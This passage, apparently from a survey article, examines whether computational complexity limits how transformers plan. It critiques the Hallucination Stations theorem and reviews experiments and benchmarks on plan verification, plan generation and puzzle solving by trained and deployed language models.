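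Studies of larger models do find that they adjust their computation to the problem. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) cites several that report more reasoning tokens on harder questions. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) finds that the number of thinking tokens Gemini 3.0 Pro uses grows linearly with the complexity of the plan, and takes this as evidence that the model works through an algorithm step by step. This correlation can't establish that the extra tokens carry out the computation that solves the problem, since a model could write more only because longer solutions usually come with longer explanations. But it is hard to reconcile with a general claim that reasoning models don't adjust their computation to the problem.

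In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), Kambhampati did not use the constant-time argument to explain how the models behave. Kambhampati accepts that they work, and places them between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. Kambhampati hypothesizes that intermediate tokens help by filling the context with text that makes a correct continuation more likely, and that their meaning may not matter. In this account, training gives each model an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps it can follow, which is longer in newer models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies in the same article that some well-known failures came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

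Kambhampati has therefore moved from a limit that would apply to every transformer to one that depends on training. Researchers can find where the second limit lies for a particular model by running experiments, but not by using complexity theory.

### The theorem in *Hallucination Stations*

In July 2025, Sikka and Sikka published a more ambitious version of the argument in *Hallucination Stations*, with a theorem meant to show that language models, and agents built on them, must fail at tasks above a certain complexity. Varin Sikka was at Stanford, and his father Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, was at VianAI Systems. The paper got little attention until Wired featured it in January 2026. Vishal Sikka told Wired, speaking of agents, "There is no way they can be reliable," as quoted in Landymore's Futurism article *AI Agents Are Mathematically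 Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*.

The argument for their Theorem 1 runs as follows:

1. Given N tokens, each represented by d numbers, a model performs about N² × d operations, whatever the tokens say.
2. By the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, machines with substantially more time can solve strictly more problems. For example, some problems can be solved in time n³ but not in time n².
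3. A prompt can contain a task involving n items, with n smaller than N, that takes time n³ or more.
4. Therefore a model or agent that receives such a prompt will "unavoidably hallucinate".

Steps 1 and 2 are broadly sound for a single pass over a long input, but the estimate in step 1 is rough, as the paper's own measurement shows. Llama-3.2-3B performed about 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt. With d = 3,072, N² × d is under 900,000, or 25 million across all 28 layers. Nearly all the operations come from a term that Sikka and Sikka drop because it matters less for long inputs. This term is about two operations per token for each of the model's 3.2 billion weights.

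The serious mistake is to treat a limit on one pass as a limit on the whole answer. A model that writes T tokens makes T passes, so its total computation grows with the length of its answer. The paper's first example is to list every string of k tokens from a given set. With two tokens and k = 10, there are 1,024 strings of 10 tokens each, so the model makes 10,240 passes. The list may be too long to finish, but that limit comes from the number of tokens, not the computation per token.

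The commenter hwayne, replying to yonkeltron's link to *Hallucination Stations*, compares the paper's proof to an argument that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a constant amount of work per clock cycle. The comparison is apt because a suitable transformer can carry out any algorithm with enough passes, as the theorems on chain of thought show.

Sikka and Sikka also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reaches it by accident, without carrying out the task properly, so "unavoidably hallucinate" doesn't mean that the answer is wrong. The time hierarchy theorem implies only that any program too fast for a certain problem fails on some inputs, and the program may be right on all the others.

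### Hard problems and slow methods

The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that hard problems exist, but its proof constructs an artificial one and doesn't show that matrix multiplication or route planning is hard. Showing that a particular task is hard requires a lower bound, which is a proof that every method needs at least a certain amount of time. Sikka and Sikka instead give the running time of a familiar method, which shows only that the task needs no more time than that.

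Faster methods are known for several of the examples in this debate:

| Task | Cost of the obvious method | Cost of a known faster method |
|---|---|---|
| Find four of n numbers with a given sum | About n⁴ | About n² log n, by sorting the sums of pairs |
| Multiply two n×n matrices | n³ | About n^2.81, by Strassen's method of 1969 |
| Check a claimed product of two n×n matrices | n³, by multiplying again | About n² per random test |
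| Find the shortest tour of 20 cities | About 6 × 10¹⁶ tours to compare | About 4 × 10⁸ steps, by building up from shorter routes |

Even the standard, slow method of multiplying matrices doesn't exceed the paper's threshold. Two n×n matrices have 2n² entries, so N, the number of tokens in a prompt that contains them, is at least 2n². For n = 100, N is at least 20,000 and N² at least 400 million, while the standard method takes only a million multiplications. The paper predicts failure when the dimensions of the matrices exceed the size of the model's vocabulary, which is around 100,000 tokens. A 100,000×100,000 matrix has ten billion entries, far too many to fit in a prompt.

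The condition n < N causes a similar problem for cubic tasks in general, because n³ can then exceed N² × d only when N is larger than d. For the Llama model, this requires a prompt of more than 3,072 tokens.

The tour of 20 cities is the most striking case. Held and Karp's 1962 method finds the shortest tour in about 420 million steps, and Llama performed about 260 times as many operations on its 17-token prompt. Counting operations therefore can't show that the task is out of reach, although Llama would still need to perform the right operations in the right order to find the tour in one pass. Sikka and Sikka stipulate that the check must compare the tour with every other one and must not use bounds or heuristics, which makes the task slow by ruling out the better methods.

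### Checking tours and checking plans

The paper also claims that one agent cannot reliably check another's work, because verification is often harder than the task. Sikka and Sikka argue that if a problem takes time n³ or more, checking a solution will in general take at least as long.

Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. One can check whether an n × n matrix C is the product of A and B by picking a random list x of n zeros and ones and comparing A(Bx) with Cx. This takes three matrix-by-list products, each with n² multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so 20 independent tests all miss the error less than one time in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows, 20 tests take 60 million multiplications, while computing AB by the standard method takes a billion.

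hwayne makes the general point that a problem can take exponential time to solve and polynomial time to check, as NP-complete problems appear to. That is right, but the paper's example is better than the criticism suggests. The travelling-salesman question it poses is whether a given tour is the shortest, and a tour doesn't come with a proof that no shorter one exists. Checking this is hard in the worst case unless P = NP. Checking that a tour visits every city and stays within a stated distance is easy.

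In planning, too, a program can check that a plan is valid by going through its actions once, and a Blocksworld plan for 100 blocks needs at most 200 moves. Confirming that no shorter plan exists, or that no plan exists at all, can be much harder. An agent that only has to check a satisficing plan therefore avoids the difficulty in the travelling-salesman example, unless the plan is enormously long.

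### Their reply on reasoning models

Sikka and Sikka consider whether the theorem still applies to models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which write thousands of tokens before answering. Their intuition is that it does, and they give two reasons, but they leave a rigorous analysis for later work.

One argument is that each step in a chain of thought still has the same limited complexity, and a single step may need more. But a step that is too big for one forward pass can usually be divided into smaller ones. When a chain of thought simulates a Turing machine, each token carries out one step small enough for a single pass. The limit on each pass then determines how many tokens the computation takes, not whether the model can do it.

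The other reason is that the number of reasoning tokens is far smaller than many tasks require. This argument is much better because it doesn't depend on N² × d and it holds for models that reason at length. It also fits Sikka and Sikka's concession that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". A group makes more passes than one model, but a single model can also make more passes by writing for longer. If extra passes help a group, the computation in one pass can't be what limits an agent.

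In the interview that Landymore quotes, Vishal Sikka similarly conceded that although a "pure" language model has this limitation, people can build components around it that overcome it. For instance, an agent that writes and runs a program adds the program's computation to its own. Most agents use such tools, so the step in Theorem 1 from language models to agents fails even if the rest holds.

### What a token budget rules out

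A correct version of the theorem has to count all the tokens. Suppose a transformer may write at most n intermediate tokens on an input of length n. By Merrill and Sabharwal's time limit, a Turing machine can reproduce the computation in roughly n² steps. The time hierarchy theorem then implies that there is a problem solvable in time n³ that no transformer with this budget can solve. If the budget is raised to n² tokens, the same argument gives an unsolvable problem for these transformers that a Turing machine can solve in time n⁵. Theorem 1 was meant to establish this kind of limit, but the problems this argument yields are still artificial.

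For planning, the memory limit on chains of thought implies more directly that a model with the same token budget for every instance must answer some instances wrongly or not at all, whatever its weights. This still holds if the budget grows polynomially with instance size, provided that P ≠ PSPACE.

Simple counting is enough to prove that a model can't write out some plans. The shortest plan for the binary counter with 17 facts has 131,071 actions. A model limited to 100,000 tokens can't list them all, even if each action takes one token and it spends none on reasoning. A conventional planner or a person with room for only 100,000 actions couldn't either. A short program that describes the plan would fit, if the user accepts one.

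The result for yes-or-no answers is harder to apply to a real model. Its context window is limited, so it can receive only finitely many prompts, and a theorem about instances of unlimited size doesn't show that the model gets any of those wrong. A planning instance with a few hundred facts fits easily into a modern context window, and no known method would settle every such instance within 100,000 tokens. A model is therefore very likely to give a wrong answer or no answer on some of them, but this isn't proven, and they may not be instances that anyone wants solved.

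A model can still avoid hallucinating by stopping and reporting that it has no answer. Landymore notes that OpenAI researchers therefore reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable, but adds that popular chatbots rarely admit uncertainty. An external checker can also prevent wrong answers, as in LLM-Modulo, the framework that Kambhampati and colleagues recommend, where a language model proposes plans and a separate program accepts only the valid ones. With a fixed budget, such a system leaves some solvable instances unanswered but never outputs an invalid plan. Unless NP = PSPACE, however, claims that no plan exists don't always have a short proof for the checker to test.

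## Experiments with transformers trained on planning tasks

A transformer can fail at a planning task because no setting of its weights would work, or because training didn't find one that would. Circuit bounds predict only the first kind of failure. To find the cause of particular failures, researchers train small transformers on planning tasks of known difficulty. Suitable weights exist for most of these tasks, so the main question is whether training finds them.

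The usual test is length generalization, or success on inputs longer than any seen in training. A model that has learned a correct procedure should be able to keep applying it as problems grow, while one that relies on patterns in short problems will probably start to fail.

### Programs that predict length generalization

C-RASP is a small programming language for describing computations that transformers can do with attention. A program can count the earlier positions in a text that have some property, add and subtract such counts, and compare them. For example, it can check whether a text has more opening than closing brackets by comparing the two counts. A common variant also lets programs look back a fixed number of positions.

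*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 theorem that an idealised learner will generalise to longer inputs on any task for which a C-RASP program exists. This learner considers a restricted set of transformers, keeps those that are right on every input up to half the target length, and picks the simplest. The restrictions leave only finitely many candidate algorithms, and each wrong one is eliminated once the training inputs are long enough to include one it gets wrong. The theorem doesn't specify how long the inputs have to be, and real training uses gradient descent on a sample of inputs. C-RASP therefore predicts how real transformers will generalise but doesn't guarantee it, though its predictions have done well in experiments so far.

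Two simple tasks, parity and flip-flop, have no C-RASP program. In flip-flop, the input is a string of the letters a, b and e, and the task is to decide whether the last letter other than e is a b. TC0 circuits can do both tasks, so C-RASP sets a stricter limit than the circuit bound does.

C-RASP also assumes a fixed vocabulary, but a larger planning problem may contain objects that were absent from training. Sarrof and colleagues therefore introduce C\*-RASP, which can test whether two names match even if both are new. For example, to check that a robot may pick up ball 7 in room 2, a program can look for an earlier fact that mentions the same ball and the same room. Sarrof and colleagues prove that the idealised learner generalises to longer inputs and larger vocabularies together if a C\*-RASP program exists for the task.

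### Checking a plan by counting

Sarrof and colleagues apply this to plan verification. The model reads an initial state, a plan and a goal, and has to decide whether the plan is valid. This means working out which facts hold before each action and at the end. They identify two kinds of domain in which counting is enough:

- In a delete-free domain, actions never make a fact false. A fact holds if it was true at the start or if at least one action has made it true.
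- In a well-formed domain, every effect of an action changes something. An action never makes a fact true that is true already, or false that is false already.

Blocksworld, as described earlier, is well-formed. A block that moves from another block to the table cannot have been on the table before. In such a domain, the actions that make a given fact true must alternate with those that make it false. One can therefore find out whether the fact holds by calculating

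(1 if it was true at the start, otherwise 0) + (times made true) − (times made false)

The result is 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it doesn't. This takes only counting and matching names, so a C\*-RASP program can verify plans in any well-formed or delete-free domain.

General STRIPS allows redundant effects, which break this method. In a domain called Colors, actions add balls of some colour to a bag or remove all balls of that colour. In the standard version, a plan may add red to a bag that already has red, or remove it from a bag that has none. "Add red, remove red" leaves the bag without red and "remove red, add red" leaves it with red, although the counts are the same, so the checker has to find the last action that added or removed red. This is the flip-flop task, where b stands for adding red, a for removing it, and e for every other action. Sarrof and colleagues use this equivalence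 to prove that some STRIPS domains have no C\*-RASP program, even with a fixed set of objects.

Conditional effects, which depend on the current state, cause a different problem. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours, turning on those that were off and turning off those that were on. Whether a light ends up on therefore depends on the parity of the total number of presses of it and its neighbours, and parity has no C\*-RASP program either.

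### Heavy Grippers, Colors and Lights Out

To test these predictions, Sarrof and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on plans of 11 to 100 actions, half of them valid. They tested the models on plans of 101 to 200 actions, using four random seeds for each version of each domain. The invalid plans were often close to valid ones. In Colors, for example, they differed from a valid plan by one action, which left the goal unmet.

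In Heavy Grippers, a robot carries balls between rooms. Dropping a ball or lifting a heavy one drains the battery, and moving recharges it. For this domain and Colors, Sarrof and colleagues also tested the effect of more objects separately from the effect of longer plans. The table gives the hardest setting of each kind of test. Guessing would score 50%.

| Domain | Version | C\*-RASP program? | Accuracy with 100 actions and the most objects | Accuracy on the longest plans |
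|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy Grippers | Well-formed | Yes | 100% | 98.1% |
| Heavy Grippers | Delete-free | Yes | 96.2% | 90.1% |
| Colors | Well-formed | Yes | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Colors | Standard STRIPS | No | 66.6% | 63.5% |

Accuracy on the standard version of Colors declined gradually. With 100 actions, it was 80% for 13 objects, 72% for 14 and 67% for 15. These averages exclude one seed that never learned even the shorter plans well. The delete-free results also declined somewhat, so the existence of a program does not guarantee perfect generalization in practice.

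The contrast was sharpest in Lights Out, where the models were nearly perfect at all plan lengths in the well-formed version but stayed at chance in the version with conditional effects, even on plans of the lengths they had trained on. This is worse than the theory predicts, which is only that such models fail on longer plans.

However, the well-formed version of Lights Out makes the task easier in another way. It has a separate action for each light and each on/off combination of the lights that the press affects, which comes to 512 actions on a 5×5 grid. Each action's name therefore shows which of these lights were on when it was used, so the model can read off much of what it would otherwise have to work out.

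Well-formed domains seem to be common. Sarrof and colleagues examined the ten domains from the Learning Track of the 2023 International Planning Competition by hand and judged seven to be well-formed. In Ferry, for example, a car can't board when it is already on board, because every car starts at exactly one place. Satellite is not well-formed, because a satellite may take a picture it has already taken.

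These results bear on planning only indirectly, because checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A STRIPS plan is valid if, for each precondition and goal, the last action that affected the fact made it true, or the fact was true at the start and no action affected it. Constant-depth circuits can check all these conditions in parallel, without gates that count. Finding a plan is PSPACE-complete, so a model that verifies plans perfectly may still be unable to find them.

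A model that can't verify arbitrary plans might still produce good ones, since it could avoid redundant actions. Sarrof and colleagues point out that their proofs rely on valid plans that contain loops, which shortest plans never do. In their talk slides, they describe extending the theory to plan generation as "not trivial".

### Finding the last relevant action

A small change to attention can fix the difficulty with redundant effects. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained transformers on sequences of actions from five planning domains. The models had to learn which actions could come next from examples of possible and impossible sequences, without seeing any states.

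Some of these models used stick-breaking attention. Suppose that S(i, k) is a score between 0 and 1 for how relevant action k is to action i. The weight on an earlier action j is then

S(i, j) × (1 − S(i, j+1)) × … × (1 − S(i, i−1))

Each relevant action reduces the weight left for earlier actions. If all the scores are 0 or 1, the latest relevant action gets all the weight. For scores of 1, 0, 1, 0 from oldest to newest, the weights are 0, 0, 1, 0.

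Transformers with this kind of attention reached nearly perfect training accuracy and generalised well to long sequences, while standard transformers did not generalise to them. Both kinds have a fixed number of layers, and TC0 circuits can compute the product in the formula, so the model stays in TC0 after the change, but the right procedure becomes easier to learn.

Núñez-Molina and colleagues also extracted explicit STRIPS actions from their trained models and gave them to conventional planners, which could solve problems with new initial states and goals. An action model extracted from a transformer trained on shorter sequences was still accurate for long ones. Here the transformer learns the rules of the domain, and a separate program does the planning.

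### Chains of thought on longer problems

Chain of thought runs into the same difficulty. A transformer that simulates a Turing machine with one token per step has to find the last visit to a tape cell. It can instead treat the context window as a queue, but then it has to copy long stretches of text. Transformers have trouble generalizing both operations to longer inputs.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, turn this into a theorem. They assume a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings, which are the signals that tell a transformer where each token is. Under these conditions, any yes-or-no problem that a C-RASP program can solve with chain of thought is in TC0, however long the chain. Planning is almost certainly outside even non-uniform TC0. So although some weights let a transformer decide plan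 existence with a long enough chain, a model that learned from short examples probably couldn't extend the method to all longer ones. (Jiang and colleagues' simulation of arbitrary Turing machines avoids this limit by using a different positional encoding.)

Kraus and colleagues also found a way around the limit. They give each tape cell its own marker, so that the vocabulary grows with the problem, and record only changes, such as "cell 7 went from 0 to 1". The model determines what a cell contains by comparing how often the cell went from 0 to 1 with how often it went back, the same counting that works in well-formed domains. They prove that the idealised learner can then learn to simulate any Turing machine, using a number of tokens proportional to the machine's running time.

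In experiments, ordinary chains of thought did not generalise to longer problems on parity, evaluating logical formulas or tracking shuffles. Markers and records of changes improved the results. The same ideas helped when used to prompt existing language models with up to 70 billion parameters.

### Joining routes seen in training

*ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studied a simplified version of plan generation in which the model has to find a route through a directed graph, such as the graph of states in Blocksworld. The model trains on sample routes, each preceded by its start and destination, but never sees the graph itself. It then has to write routes between new pairs of nodes.

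Two tables are enough to find a path between two points in a network without error. One records which points are joined by an arrow, and the other records which points can reach which destinations. At each step, the model chooses a point that is next to the current one and can reach the destination. Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with a single layer and one attention head can store both tables in its weights, provided that its vectors have about as many entries as there are points.

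Training fills in only part of the second table. For a simplified transformer to learn that a point can reach a destination, the point must appear somewhere after the start of a training route to that destination. Suppose the data contain the routes A–B–C and C–D–E, which together form a route from A to E. No training route to E passes through B, so the model does not learn to choose B on the way to E.

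Ordinary transformers failed in the same way. In graphs of 100 to 500 points, they were usually much less accurate on pairs that required joining several pieces of training routes. Going from one layer to six made little difference. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. To predict the next token as well as possible, the model has to match the frequencies in its training data, so favouring steps that never occur there would make it less accurate on that data.

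Later work therefore changed the training objective. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) describes training a model to predict the next two tokens at once. If the model has learned that D can reach E and that an arrow leads from C to D, it can then learn that C can reach E. This improved accuracy on pairs that required joining routes. The model can also learn a few arrows that don't exist, but in the experiments the benefit outweighed the harm.

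### What reinforcement learning can teach

Reinforcement learning lets a model generate its own attempts and rewards the successful ones. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses it on the same route-finding task. The paper proves that, with a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 otherwise, a basic policy-gradient update is the same as supervised training on the valid routes the model has just generated. The advantage comes from exploration, because the model sometimes finds a valid route that was not in its original data and learns from it.

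As a side effect, the model's routes become less varied, and variety keeps falling even after the model solves every training pair. A penalty for moving away from the original model preserves variety but can reduce accuracy. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each step, can preserve variety without reducing accuracy, but only with rewards for individual steps as well as for the result. Results on a Blocksworld graph were consistent with this analysis.

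A model that learns only from successful attempts learns nothing if it never succeeds. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* shows how much this can matter, using a task whose input lists the arrows of two separate chains of n points in any order, followed by a starting point. The model must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this reliably in one step. But even a one-layer transformer can do it by writing out each point in turn until it reaches the end.

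Although the reward depends only on the final answer, training can lead the model to follow the chain step by step. This takes polynomial time if a fixed share of the training examples start close to the end of their chain and, as the proof also assumes, the rest start far from it. If every example instead starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model hardly changes even after a training time exponential in n. Before training, the model often jumps from one chain to the other, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end, so on a long chain the reward gives almost no information about which steps were good.

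The proof covers only a one-layer transformer with simplified attention and idealised training, but experiments with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an existing language model, are consistent with it. The model was trained on systems of equations, with a reward for correct answers, and tested on systems of difficulty 15. It got 52.9% right after training only on difficulty 15, and training only on very easy problems didn't work either. Training on a mixture of difficulties 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mixture of 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, although it contained nothing as hard as the test.

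The lesson probably applies to planning too, although these were not planning problems. In Blocksworld, a trainer can supply problems with fewer blocks. But in a domain without easy problems that resemble the hard ones, a reward for valid plans may teach a transformer very little, even if suitable weights exist.

### Planning from a problem description

A general planner has to solve new problems. PlanGPT, a transformer from 2024, learns to do this within one domain. Given the facts of the initial state and goal, it generates a plan. Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning*, argue that it has trouble with larger problems partly because the same problem can be written in many ways. Eight names can be assigned to eight objects in 40,320 ways, and the facts can appear in any order. These choices change only the names in the plan.

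Fritzsche and colleagues trained a model on pairs of copies of each problem that differed only in the names of the objects. Besides the usual training objective, they penalised differences between the model's attention weights and internal vectors on the two copies. They also removed position information from the input so that the order of the facts no longer mattered. They trained their models and PlanGPT for 12 hours each on problems from Blocksworld, Gripper, Visitall and Logistics, and tested them on larger ones.

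PlanGPT solved at most 2% of the larger problems in any domain. The new models' best results were between 13% and 79% in three domains and zero in Logistics. These results relied on another program, which ruled out inapplicable actions and, in two domains, also gave the model the updated state after every action. When the plan-writing model produced whole plans unaided, it solved at most 7% of the larger problems. Even so, for several problems it found shorter plans in seconds than the conventional planner LAMA found in two hours.

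Logistics problems have short, simple plans, so a lack of them doesn't explain the score of zero. Trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between airports, so a planner can deliver the packages one at a time with at most 12 actions each. Even on problems about the same size as those in training, the new models' best score was 26%. Fritzsche and colleagues note that graph neural networks, another kind of model, also fail to generalize to larger Logistics problems because of limits on what they can express. Those limits concern which graphs a network can tell apart and are separate from the bound on circuit depth.

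### Supplying the procedure

In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) get much better results by teaching the model a planning procedure and storing its intermediate work outside the model. In their architecture, Chain of Computation, the model reads one instruction from an external memory, then writes actions, new instructions, and a pointer to the instruction it should read next. Each pass therefore has a short input, however long the plan becomes.

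The researchers choose the procedure, which for Blocksworld is the usual method of putting every block on the table first. In the Pancake Puzzle, a player sorts a stack by flipping some number of pancakes from the top, and the chosen procedure is to bring the largest unsorted pancake to the top and then flip it into place. After training on 500 problems of each size from 5 to 40, the model solved all 50 new test problems of every size in both domains. Thirty training problems per size were nearly enough, but with five per size the model solved none of the test problems with 40 blocks or 40 pancakes.

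The Towers of Hanoi results depended on how the memory worked. Futuhi and Sturtevant withheld some individual instructions from training, then tested the model on towers of 1 to 15 discs. The average success rate was 92% with 5% of the instructions withheld, 70% with 35%, and 41% with half. Most errors came from calculating pointers, because the instruction numbers became very large and many were new to the model. When the researchers handled this arithmetic separately, the model solved every tower.

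Replacing the numbered memory with a stack, where the model always reads the top instruction, also removed the problem. The model then solved every tower of up to 20 discs with 15% of the instructions withheld. A tower of 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, so this is strong evidence that a small transformer can execute a very long plan reliably. But the recursive procedure needs at most 240 different instructions for 20 discs (a call and a move for each disc and ordered pair of pegs), so the model only has to get a small set of responses right and repeat them.

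Futuhi and Sturtevant also taught a model depth-first search, which follows one path until it gets stuck and then backs up. The model solved 449 of 450 searches in new mazes of up to 31×31 cells. Depth-first search is a general method, but these mazes had no loops, so the search could not loop either. In a planning problem with n facts, depth-first search may have to explore up to 2ⁿ states.

The study shows that a transformer can learn to execute a planning procedure reliably, at least when each step is small and the model doesn't have to search a long text for its current state. It doesn't test length generalization, because all the test problems were within the range of sizes used in training. It also doesn't address how to find a suitable procedure for a new domain.

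### Separating training failures from circuit bounds

If a transformer of the same fixed depth succeeds after a change in training, attention or memory, a limit on what one pass can compute did not cause the original failure. By this test, most of the failures above have other causes. Successes after rewording the problem need more careful interpretation, because the new wording may put some of the answer into the input, as in Lights Out.

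| Failure | Is the computation possible in one pass? | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying longer plans in standard Colors | Yes | Ruling out redundant actions |
| Verifying Lights Out plans with conditional effects | Yes, with gates that count | Actions that reveal which lights were on |
| Predicting possible actions in long sequences | Yes | Stick-breaking attention |
| Joining routes from training | Yes, for any one graph | Predicting two tokens at once |
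| Calculating pointers in Hanoi | Yes | A stack, or separate arithmetic |
| Naming the end of a long chain without intermediate steps | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Writing out the steps |

The circuit bound predicts only the last failure, and chain of thought removes it. The bound could also matter for verifying plans with conditional effects in general, though not in Lights Out. An action with the effect "if x and y are true, z becomes true" works like an AND gate, so a plan can encode any logic circuit, and evaluating a circuit is P-complete.

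None of these experiments trains a transformer on planning problems known to be PSPACE-hard, so none directly tests the bound on general planning. Training one on Sokoban would be a more direct test, but a failure would be hard to interpret. The transformer might get an instance wrong because no setting of its weights could solve every instance, or because training found poor weights. A success would not contradict the theorem, since any test covers only puzzles up to some size.

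## Tests of deployed language models on planning problems

A benchmark measures how often a language model finds a valid plan, but not why it fails. If computational complexity were the cause, models would fail more often as problems required more computation. Renaming the objects in a problem would make no difference, and models would still solve problems that have a fast algorithm at sizes where they could no longer solve others. Most published tests vary only object names or problem size, so they can rule out this explanation in particular cases more easily than they can confirm it.

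### PlanBench and disguised names

The longest record of such tests comes from *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark from Kambhampati's group. For years the group retested new models on the same 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps, counting lifting a block and putting it down as separate steps. In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved about 34% of the problems and that Llama 3.1 405B, the best ordinary language model, solved 62.6%.

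The tests also included Mystery Blocksworld, which contains the same problems as Blocksworld but with unrelated words in place of the usual names. GPT-4 solved 26 of the 600 problems when the prompt included a worked example and only one problem when it didn't. No ordinary model tested reached 5%.

Renaming doesn't change the problem's complexity, and five blocks have only 501 possible arrangements, so complexity can't explain this drop. The group also gave GPT-4 the translation back into ordinary Blocksworld terms. This should have removed the difficulty for a model that could translate first and then plan, but GPT-4's accuracy rose only to 10%. It apparently relied so heavily on familiar wording that it could not use the translation.

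Later models can often solve disguised problems by writing more. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 with chain of thought solved 92% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, using 556 tokens on average, and 18% of disguised ones, using 3,837. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, did well on both, but its successful solutions to disguised problems typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens. Token count is therefore a poor measure of a problem's complexity, since renaming alone can multiply the number of tokens a model uses.

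Some newer models get nearly perfect scores on PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without outside help, averaged 97% over four sets of problems, two of them disguised. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, and its scores varied widely between sets.

### OpenAI's o1 on longer plans

OpenAI's o1-preview was the first model to do well on PlanBench. It solved 97.8% of the 600 ordinary problems and 52.8% of the Mystery versions. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) also tested it with random strings as names, in case the Mystery wording had leaked into the training data, and accuracy fell to 37.3%. In Logistics, accuracy was 94% with ordinary names and 52% with random ones.

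Problem size had an even larger effect. On 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans had 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%, mostly problems that needed fewer than 28 steps. This test can't separate the effect of more blocks from that of longer plans, because they increased together.

Neither makes Blocksworld hard in the relevant sense. Any valid plan counted, and the usual method of putting every block on the table first takes at most 80 steps for 20 blocks. No result in complexity theory rules out a model carrying out that method with a few thousand tokens. The group suspected a cap on hidden tokens, which might have contributed to the failures, as might ordinary mistakes.

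The group also tested whether o1-preview could tell when a problem has no plan, which is closer to the question in the theorem. They made 100 of the small problems unsolvable by adding one condition to each goal. The model correctly called 27 impossible and wrote a full, necessarily invalid plan for 54. With random names it recognised 16, and it wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

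Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general, but not in Blocksworld. Any consistent arrangement of blocks can be reached from any other, so each of the unsolvable problems must have had a contradictory goal. A model could have detected the contradiction by checking the goal alone.

### Collapse on larger puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase gradually. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and Claude and R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

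One puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping forwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present. The last was a form of Blocksworld with room for only three stacks, so a solver could not put every block directly on the table.

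Accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four puzzles once they were large enough. The table gives an approximate size at which this happened, though the size varied between models. The last column gives the number of conceivable positions, which is an upper limit on how many a program would have to search.

| Puzzle | Size at collapse | Moves needed | Conceivable positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 | 128 |
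| Checker Jumping | 4 pieces of each colour | 24 | 630 |
| Towers of Hanoi | 8 discs | 255 | 6,561 |
| Blocksworld with three stacks | 30 blocks | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks | About 10³⁵ |

Accuracy fell as plans got longer within each puzzle, but neither plan length nor the number of positions predicts where accuracy collapses from one puzzle to another. River Crossing with three pairs has few enough positions for a person to search them all with a pencil, yet Claude typically broke a rule by the fourth move. It solved Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that computational complexity doesn't predict which puzzles will be hard for a model. They suggest that the web has few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles to learn from.

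They also found that the models wrote more as puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point of collapse, although most were well below their token limits. If the models were running out of computation, one would expect them to use all the steps they had. Stopping early looks more like a behavior learned in training.

The most surprising result was that giving the models an algorithm did not help. For Tower of Hanoi, the prompt contained the standard recursive procedure, yet accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as it did without the procedure. This suggests that the models had difficulty carrying out the steps, not finding them. The evidence from Checker Jumping is weaker because the pseudocode in that prompt was a backtracking search, which tries moves until some sequence reaches the goal. Even a model that followed it exactly still had to do the searching.

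### Replies and follow-up runs

The study drew immediate criticism. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objects that the test conflated the ability to solve the Tower of Hanoi with the ability to write out every move. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disc solution but not for a 13-disc solution. Some models stopped partway and wrote that the pattern continued. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 discs, several models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though in only a few trials.

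This objection holds for the tallest towers, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those with more than 12 discs from a revised version. But it doesn't explain the failures at eight discs, where the whole solution takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have. Shojaee and colleagues reply in the revised version that with eight discs the models made illegal moves at around move 40, long before length could matter.

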